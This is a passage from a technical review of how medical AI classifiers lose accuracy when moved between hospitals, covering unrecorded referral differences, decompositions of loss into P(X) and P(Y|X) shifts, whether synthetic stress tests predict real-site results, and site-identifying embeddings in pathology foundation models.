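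The constructed shifts used simple shapes, toys, faces and clothes. The spurious correlation was also nearly perfect, so a weaker shortcut might not dominate as much. One of the three natural datasets contained tumour slides from several hospitals, but nobody could switch its shifts on and off separately. The study is good evidence that losses from different shifts do not simply add up, but it cannot show how large the interactions are in medicine.

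Testing every combination of differences between hospitals is impractical. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared 48 measurements in three intensive care databases. Between any two databases, 18 to 29 of the measurements differed significantly in their average, spread, minimum and maximum. Even 18 differences, each either present or absent, would give 262,144 combinations. Many of the differences may be harmless, since large databases make even small ones statistically significant. But learning which combinations occur in practice requires data from many hospitals, and Jeanselme and colleagues point out that few public datasets cover more than one hospital.

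Differences between hospitals can also cancel out. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes a simulation in which the new patients were more varied, which makes them easier to rank, but the predictors were less informative. These effects offset each other so closely that a test based on the change in AUROC found no difference between the populations. A tester who tried to simulate such a hospital by matching its AUROC would conclude that no change was needed.

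### Using the same measurements at both sites is not enough

If hospitals record different things, an obvious remedy is to use only the measurements they share. Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, tried this with a model that predicts a patient's average blood pressure in intensive care. Their model estimates a number instead of making a diagnosis, so they scored it with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

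An R² of 1 means perfect predictions. Predicting the average for everyone gives 0, and a negative value is worse than that.

The researchers trained the model on patients from a Boston hospital and tested it on eICU patients from many US hospitals. The model used 22 measurements. Some of these were missing from eICU, so the researchers filled them in with typical Boston values. R² for systolic pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure numbers) was 0.248 in Boston and −0.024 in eICU. They then trained a model on only the 16 measurements available in both databases, such as age, heart rate and sodium. Its R² was 0.214 in Boston and −0.115 in eICU.

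Reweighting the Boston patients to resemble those in eICU did not help (R² = −0.141). Azam and Singh conclude that the same measurements relate to blood pressure differently at different institutions. This is plausible even for heart rate. One of the 16 inputs was the standard deviation of heart rate over the stay, which can depend on how often staff record heart rate, and the frequency of vital sign recordings differed greatly between the two databases.

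But the study leaves other explanations open. Only 1,060 of the 5,000 extracted eICU patients had complete data, and such patients may be unusual. The two eICU tests also cannot have used the same patients, because the typical error was smaller with 16 measurements (17.3 mmHg) than with 22 (18.7 mmHg), although R² was worse. That is possible only if blood pressure varied less among the patients in the 16-measurement test, with a standard deviation of about 16.4 mmHg instead of 18.5. The drop in R² from −0.024 to −0.115 therefore does not show that the smaller set of measurements transfers worse.

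A constant offset could also explain the poor result. If the 16-measurement model were as informative in eICU as in Boston, but its predictions were all about 9 mmHg too high, R² would fall from 0.214 to −0.115. Such an offset could arise if hospitals measured blood pressure differently, and a few local readings would be enough to correct it. Azam and Singh tried recalibrating the predictions, which raised R² only to 0.024. However, they describe fitting the correction on Boston patients, whose data could not have shown an offset at other hospitals.

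Hernandez and colleagues found a similar problem in a diagnostic task. They trained classifiers on 547 microscope slides of breast tissue and tested them on 118 slides from a hospital in Granada. One task was to distinguish harmless tissue from atypical lesions, which are abnormal but not cancerous. The AUROC on the original collection was 0.75 to 0.79, depending on which of four foundation models supplied the image features. After reweighting that collection to match the hospital's mix of lesions, they predicted an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.83 in Granada, but the actual AUROC was 0.45 to 0.60.

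The researchers had also set a threshold meant to catch at least 94% of slides with an atypical or more serious lesion. At that threshold, specificity was 48% to 53% on the original collection and 0% to 7% in Granada, where nearly every harmless slide was flagged.

Hernandez and colleagues attribute the loss to differences in how the two sites produced the images. The sites used scanners from different makers, and a separate classifier could identify an image's site from a small patch of fat, which has no diagnostic content. This shows that the images differed, but not that the difference caused the errors. For three of the four foundation models, removing the differences between sites from the image features raised specificity by only 2 to 5 percentage points. Standardising the colours did not reliably help either, so a stress test that altered only the stain colour would probably have missed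 most of the problem.

The comparison of harmless and atypical tissue also uses only 15 atypical slides from Granada. A pathologist chose each of the hospital's slides because it showed a single kind of tissue or lesion, so the harmless slides may look different from ordinary ones.

### Some differences are never recorded

A patient's route to a hospital affects the chance of disease, but it may leave no trace in an image or a blood result. Let U be an unrecorded fact, such as whether another doctor had already found something suspicious. Then

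P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,U) · P(U|X), summed over the possible values of U.

Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray means disease in 60% of patients referred by a specialist and in 10% of those who came for a routine check. At a hospital where 80% of patients with this shadow are referrals, the shadow means disease in 50% of cases (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%). Where only 20% are referrals, it means disease in 20% of cases. The disease and the images are the same at both hospitals, but P(Y|X) differs because the share of referrals differs, and neither dataset records who was referred. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives unrecorded genetic differences and different standards of care as other causes of such differences.

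A study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries shows how much referral can matter (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*). The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and 10% elsewhere. The diagnostic models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. Even among cancer centres in Italy, patients' ages and tumour sizes differed. A tester could match patients on age and tumour size, but could not reproduce the judgement that led each doctor to refer a patient.

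Moving a model to a different type of hospital can also affect its performance differently for different patients. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, moving a model from community to academic hospitals lowered its AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older but raised it by 0.07 for younger ones. The researchers suggest this may be partly because community hospitals admit a higher share of their patients from nursing homes. A tester whose dataset contained only scans and ages could not simulate this difference in admissions.

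Decisions about whom to scan cause a more basic problem. If hospital A scans only patients with severe symptoms, its archive has no images of people with mild ones. Neither reweighting nor a generator trained on the archive can supply the missing images.

### Splitting a loss between P(X) and P(Y|X)

Once a new hospital has confirmed some diagnoses, researchers can estimate how much of a loss comes from different patients or images and how much from a different link between those images and the diagnosis. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a standard formula for this. Let Z_A(x) be the model's average error at hospital A for patients with features x, and Z_B(x) the same at hospital B. Then

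error at B − error at A = [E_B(Z_A) − E_A(Z_A)] + E_B(Z_B − Z_A),

where E_A and E_B are averages over each hospital's patients. The term in square brackets is the effect of the change in P(X), and the last term is the effect of the change in P(Y|X).

Among the 150 alarms in the earlier example, the first part is zero because the images are identical, and the second is 40/150, or 27 percentage points. A tester needs diagnoses from hospital B to estimate the second part, but not the first.

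The formula also needs Z_A for every kind of patient at hospital B, including kinds that hospital A never saw. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore measures the change in P(Y|X) only among kinds of patients that both sites have. It attributes the effects of moving from hospital A's patients to this shared group, and from the shared group to hospital B's patients, to changes in P(X).

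Singh, Xia and colleagues applied their method to a model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned return to hospital after discharge. They trained it at an academic hospital and tested it at a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.1%. Both kinds of change significantly harmed some groups of patients. When the researchers looked for harm from changes in P(X), they found a group making up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients for whom accuracy fell by 15.4%.

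The method linked both kinds of change most strongly to the number of emergency department visits. The researchers checked how the data had reached them and found that the two hospitals' visit counts came from different extraction procedures. After they corrected this, the change in P(X) no longer caused a significant loss in any group.

A counting difference would show up in both parts. If hospital B counted every visit twice, a patient with two visits would have a recorded value of 4. High values would become more common, which changes P(X), and a recorded 4 would mean a lower risk than before, which changes P(Y|X). The split alone therefore does not identify the cause. A tester could easily have simulated double counting, but would have had to think of it first.

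The balance between the two parts varies. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024), the accuracy of another readmission model fell from 70% to 53%, mainly because of the change in P(X). However, that model was moved from general patients to patients with heart failure, not from one hospital to another. Among the Dutch heart hospitals in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, differences between patients explained most of the gap at three sites but not at a fourth. A developer therefore cannot assume that simulating changes in P(X) will capture a fixed share of the loss at the next hospital.

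### When an unrealistic simulation is still useful

Many stress tests only check whether a classifier depends on a specific cue that should not matter, rather than predict its accuracy at a particular hospital. These simulations do not have to resemble any real site. For example, Pérez-García and colleagues used edited X-rays to show that a COVID-19 classifier had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from, even though no hospital has patients like those in the edited images.

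This defence of simulation holds only if the alteration leaves the correct diagnosis known and doesn't introduce faults that would confuse any classifier. Pérez-García and colleagues used a control to check for such faults. The cue must also be one that could plausibly differ at another hospital, since relying on a cue that is equally reliable everywhere does no harm.

A failure on a simulated difference gives the developer something specific to fix. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care in the US Midwest and tested it in the South. Earlier work had found only small drops in performance between regions, so the researchers created a larger one by changing the share of older patients in the training data. Training on data with a better balance of ages then reduced the drop by only 36.6%, even though the researchers had created part of the shift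 themselves.

Jeon and colleagues' results give some reason to hope that such repairs also help against other shifts. But passing the test shows only that a classifier does not depend on the cue the tester altered, at the strength the tester chose.

The defence does not apply when a hospital wants to know how many cancers a classifier will miss among its own patients, or which threshold to use. Both depend on the hospital's own P(Y|X), so its staff need to confirm the diagnoses of some local patients, including a sample of those the classifier marks as healthy.

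## Whether scores on simulated shifts predict results at real hospitals

A simulation that does not match any particular hospital could still be informative if classifiers that do well on simulated shifts also tend to do well at real hospitals. Researchers can check this by comparing the same models' results on simulated and real shifts. Most such comparisons use everyday photographs, and the few medical ones are small.

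### Size, direction and ranking

A synthetic test could predict how much a classifier's accuracy will change, whether it will rise or fall, or which of several classifiers will do best. Each kind of prediction needs its own statistic, because a test can succeed at one and fail at another. In this invented example, two synthetic tests predict the AUROC losses of four classifiers at a new hospital.

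| Classifier | Real loss | Loss predicted by test A | Loss predicted by test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Both tests always predict the right direction. Test A also ranks the losses correctly, though its average error is 0.065. Test B has a smaller average error, 0.02, but cannot distinguish the classifiers.

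Sign agreement, the share of cases in which the predicted and real changes have the same direction, means little when nearly all the real changes are losses. Always predicting a loss would have been correct for 81% of the algorithms in the radiology review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng.

For rankings, a common statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of classifiers and d is the difference between a classifier's predicted and real ranks. If a test ranks five classifiers correctly except for swapping two neighbours, ρ is 0.9. Because ρ depends only on the order, one classifier with an extreme score cannot dominate it, whereas it can dominate Pearson's r.

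A hospital usually cares more about how accurate a classifier is at its site than about how much accuracy the classifier lost in moving there. The classifier that loses the most may still be the most accurate at the new site if it started far enough ahead. The internal test alone may therefore rank classifiers well, and a synthetic test is worth running only if it improves that ranking.

### Everyday photographs

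In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 models trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Their synthetic shifts included 38 image corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog, and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to mislead a model. Their real shifts came from seven datasets of unmodified images. One of these, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs collected by the same procedure as the original test set.

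They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose model A falls from 80% on the original test to 75% on new photographs, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. Model B is more accurate on the new photographs, but it loses 14 points and model A loses only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore ask whether a model beats the accuracy expected from its original score. They fit a curve β to 78 models trained without any special step for robustness and define

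effective robustness = accuracy on the new data − β(accuracy on the original test).

Suppose model A scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the new photographs. If ordinary models that score 80% on the original test typically get 68% on the new photographs, model A has an effective robustness of +7 points. Suppose model B scores 90% and then 76%. If ordinary models that score 90% on the original test typically get 80% on the new photographs, model B has an effective robustness of −4 points.

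Effective robustness to the corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on the real photographs in ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24) and accounted for about 6% of its variation. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Comparisons with the other real shifts led to similar conclusions.

The correlation may be weak partly because the models differed little in their robustness to the real shift. Among the more accurate models, even the most robust scored only about 2 points above its expected accuracy on ImageNetV2. Statistical noise can easily hide a relationship when the range is so narrow.

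The 0.24 also comes from averaging many corruptions. Some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted results on newly collected datasets better than others, but none predicted them consistently across all the real shifts. Models trained on brightened or blurred images were also not much more robust on the new datasets. A developer who trained a model on one of these corruptions could therefore improve its test score without improving its performance elsewhere.

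Jeon and colleagues found that improvements tend to carry over between shifts, and they got the best overall results from simple augmentation on both synthetic and real-world datasets. Their findings may be compatible with those of Taori and colleagues. Jeon and colleagues compared accuracy on the shifted data, where a generally better method can score highest on every dataset. Taori and colleagues removed that advantage and found little improvement left to carry over.

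### Predicting accuracy without diagnoses

Some methods estimate a classifier's accuracy from unlabelled images, for example by using its confidence. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten of these methods on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they measured how closely each method's ranking of the models matched the ranking by real accuracy, and they counted a method as effective if Spearman's ρ was above 0.7.

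| Dataset | Kind of shift | Average ρ of the ten methods | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.746 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.712 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Real, different backgrounds | 0.705 | 9 |
| ObjectNet | Real, different camera positions | 0.620 | 5 |
| ImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.576 | 4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Real, new collection | 0.565 | 5 |
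| CIFAR-10.1 | Real, new collection | 0.509 | 4 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Synthetic corruption | 0.473 | 2 |

Yu, Li and colleagues conclude that the methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on real shifts. The table supports a weaker claim, because two of the four synthetic datasets were harder than some of the real ones. The two easiest synthetic datasets are also among those that earlier studies used most often, so those studies probably made the methods look more reliable than they are. (One method's scores ran in the wrong direction on all eight datasets, which lowers every average.)

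The result for NICO++ fits the distinction between a change in P(X) and a change in P(Y|X). The researchers suggest that the dataset's new backgrounds mainly change which images occur, P(X), and not the correct answer for each image, P(Y|X).

Two of the 29 datasets are medical: tumour slides from several hospitals and chest X-rays from Stanford. Both had a lower average correlation than every dataset in the table. The X-ray test compares groups of patients rather than hospitals, so only the tumour slide results are direct evidence about a change of site.

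### Direct comparisons in medicine

Few medical studies test the same models on both a simulated shift and its real counterpart. In the scanner experiment by Stammel and colleagues, generated X-rays predicted the direction of the real changes better than simple perturbations did, but did not reliably rank the classifiers.

Simulated shifts can be much more severe than real ones. In the intensive care study by Zhang and colleagues, extreme shortcuts built into the data greatly reduced model performance, but a real change of region did not reduce it.

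These results suggest that a simulation based on the actual new scanner can be more informative than an average over generic corruptions. They do not yet show how often this approach would work. Measuring that would require many hospitals, each with its own simulation and confirmed diagnoses.

### Camelyon17: tumour slides from five hospitals

Researchers can avoid the problem by building the benchmark from real sites. Camelyon17 contains microscope slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with real shifts, turned these slides into a standard test. The model classifies small patches of the slides by whether they contain tumour. Developers train it on slides from three hospitals and keep those from the other two for evaluation.

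The usual split has 302,436 patches for training, 33,560 for an internal check, and 85,054 from the test hospital. The differences between hospitals in staining, scanners and patients are real rather than simulated. But the patches come from only ten slides per hospital, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. The test set therefore contains far less independent information than 85,054 unrelated patches would, and a single unusual slide could noticeably change the result.

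Choosing a model is difficult on Camelyon17, the dataset behind the widely scattered breast cancer results mentioned earlier. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that internal and external accuracy were less closely related on this dataset than on most others.

An advantage on internal data can still carry over to external data. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built a network whose internal features rotate with the image when the image is turned by 90 degrees. On PCam, another set of tumour patches, it was 1.85 percentage points more accurate than a standard network, and its lead was 2.25 points when they moved both networks to Camelyon17. But this is one comparison between two designs, so it gives little idea of how reliable internal rankings are in general.

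### Do pathology models recognise the hospital?

Another kind of benchmark examines what a model has learned about the hospital, rather than its accuracy there. A pathology foundation model converts each tissue image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which developers can use for many diagnostic tasks. Ideally, images of the same cancer have similar embeddings whichever hospital they come from. If images from the same hospital have similar embeddings instead, a classifier built on them may learn to use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

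De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measure this with a robustness index. For each image, they find the k images with the most similar embeddings and calculate

index = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same medical centre).

The index divides the number of an image's nearest neighbours that show the same cancer by the number that come from the same centre. A neighbour can count in both numbers. If 30 of the 50 nearest neighbours show the same cancer and 40 come from the same centre, the index is 0.75. Of the ten models tested, only Virchow2 had an index above 1. The embeddings grouped more strongly by centre than by tissue or cancer type.

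*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer models, reports that the same study could predict the medical centre from the embeddings with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one model. The classification errors were attributable to similar images from the same centre, so they were not random. A model can contain information about the hospital without using it, but this pattern of errors suggests that classifiers built on these embeddings do use it.

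An index of 1 has no fixed meaning, because the index also depends on how many cancer types and centres are in the test. If the embeddings were pure noise and all groups were equally large, the index would be about 2.5 with five centres and two cancer types, but 0.2 with two centres and ten types. Scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same images with the same number of neighbours. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses 25 neighbours instead of 50, and adds a second measure of how tightly the embeddings cluster by centre.

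PathoROB is a larger benchmark of the same kind. It covers 28 biological classes, such as tissue and cancer types, from 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Its version of the index runs from 0 to 1. Kömen and colleagues, who developed PathoROB, tested 20 foundation models, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* gives their scores as 0.463 to 0.877, with none fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (ρ = 0.692), though they may also differ in other ways. Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the embeddings for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centres.

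Developers have begun to work on the problem. The 2026 study fine-tunes ten pathology models and uses PathoROB to evaluate their robustness. A higher index would show that the embeddings depend less on the centre, at least for the centres in the benchmark. A new hospital could not use the index to predict how many tumours a classifier will miss, because it measures neither sensitivity nor the effect of different diagnostic rules.

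### When internal and external accuracy rise together

On many benchmarks, the models with the highest internal accuracy also have the highest accuracy on shifted data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", because the models fall close to a straight line when internal accuracy is on one axis and external accuracy on the other. The line appears after a rescaling that stretches differences near 0% and 100%:

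Φ⁻¹(external accuracy) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(internal accuracy),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With a = −0.5 and b = 1, a model with 90% internal accuracy gets about 78% externally, and one with 95% gets about 87%. Both lose accuracy, so the line predicts the ranking even though the shift does harm. To predict the size of the loss as well, a tester needs a and b, which normally requires labelled external data.

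#### The case for good news

Miller and colleagues found strong correlations between models' scores on their original test data and on new data, across different model designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training. In the ImageNet study by Taori and colleagues, the original score explained between 83% and almost 100% of the variation in scores on four newly collected datasets. If this pattern holds at new hospitals, a developer can choose the model with the best internal score and expect improvements in that score to carry over. Training more accurate models would then be a better use of effort than guarding against shortcuts.

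One explanation is that many benchmarks contain only mild shifts. The same kinds of image are about as common in test data from inside the training distribution (ID) as in data from outside it (OOD), and a more accurate model rarely misses an image that a less accurate one gets right, so the better model will almost always stay ahead. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) summarise this argument in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*. They object that on some real datasets, models that do better on ID data tend to do worse on OOD data.

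#### The case against

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that a rising line shows a weakness in the benchmark. Suppose that in the training data, a scanner's contrast predicts the diagnosis better than a shadow on the lung does. A model that follows contrast then scores higher on the internal test than one that follows the shadow, but lower at a hospital where contrast is unrelated to disease. At a hospital where contrast is as reliable as before, the contrast model still scores higher, so testing there cannot reveal which model uses the shortcut.

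Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, state that for a test to be valid, the shortcut's link with the diagnosis must reverse or weaken enough in the new data. They show that in benchmarks where the link reverses, internal and external accuracy are not strongly positively correlated. The later paper checked the leading datasets and found that most still show a strong positive correlation. It suggests looking for natural disruptions, such as a pandemic, to build better datasets.

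Salaudeen and colleagues also looked for hidden reversals inside existing benchmarks. They trained 1,800 networks to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, using collections from Stanford, the NIH, Spain and Vietnam, and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from Boston. Across all the Boston images, internal and external accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched by computer for a large subset of the images with the lowest possible correlation, and found one of 55,000 images (77% of the total) with a correlation of −0.60.

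A made-up pair of models shows how both figures can be true.

| Model | Internal accuracy | Three-quarters of external patients | Remaining quarter | All external patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 78% | 70% | 76% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 52% | 73% |

Model 1 is worse for three patients in four but better overall, because its large advantage for the remaining quarter outweighs its small disadvantage for the others.

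The researchers used one group of networks to choose the images and another to measure the correlation. The correlation stayed positive on randomly chosen images and was near zero on the images that networks most often got wrong, so smaller samples or difficult images alone do not explain the result. The share of normal X-rays was also similar, at 39% of the selected images and 38% of the full set. On Camelyon17, similar searches found 35,000 patches from one held-out hospital and 60,000 from the other on which the correlation was below −0.3.

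It is less clear that shortcuts are the cause. If an image has the wrong label, a model that reads it correctly is marked wrong, so better models can score lower on mislabelled images. The check on the hardest images makes random labelling errors an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a consistent difference in labelling between Boston and the other sites. Such a difference is plausible, given the labelling problems that Rafferty and Rajan found.

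Some researchers reply that a correlation should not count as spurious if it helps a classifier across a whole external dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues answer that a shortcut can help on average, because both sites share the same bias, and still harm particular patients.

For a hospital choosing between products, the dispute is partly about what the benchmark should test. If models with higher internal scores also score higher at hospitals like its own, that is a good reason to prefer the model with the best internal score. But this pattern is poor evidence that the model would still work well if a local routine changed, or that it works equally well for every group of patients. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about this research, advises developers to prefer benchmarks without this pattern when testing for shortcuts, and to be wary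 of averages across datasets.

### Radiology models that combine images and text

In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (August 2026), Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur tested chest X-ray models on changes of dataset, with no synthetic shifts. They trained networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford. All the networks had the same design, but some were pretrained on everyday photographs and others on unlabelled chest X-rays.

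| Earlier training | AUROC at Stanford, final layer trained | AUROC at Stanford, last block also trained |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Unlabelled chest X-rays | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Earlier training on X-rays gave better results both times, but the researchers had not kept the results of individual runs, so they do not claim statistical significance. The table also contains no internal scores, so it cannot show whether these networks lost less accuracy or were better from the start. Taori and colleagues designed the effective robustness measure to separate those two explanations.

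Models trained on Spanish data to match X-rays with their written reports were then tested on a separate collection called OpenI. Given an X-ray, the model had to rank that X-ray's report among the top ten of 6,800 candidates. It succeeded about 20 to 22 times in 10,000, compared with 15 by chance. The models were also very poor on the Spanish data, where they succeeded about 22 to 26 times in 10,000 among 15,000 candidates, compared with 7 by chance. Most of the weakness was therefore present before the change of dataset. The score also counts a different report with the same wording as an error, so it understates how often the models found a suitable description.

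Bouaziz and colleagues could also predict from the models' embeddings which folder of the OpenI collection an X-ray came from. OpenI does not record which hospital took each X-ray, so they rightly avoid saying that this identifies the site. The method that removed the most folder information also reduced diagnostic performance the most.

The study's side experiments are a reason for caution about its main result. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the same network design had an AUROC of 0.93 in one experiment and 0.52 in another. The researchers warn against comparing the two because the tasks were set up differently. The 0.41 gap between set-ups is far larger than the 0.03 to 0.05 advantage of earlier training on X-rays, so other researchers would need to replicate that advantage before a developer relied on it.
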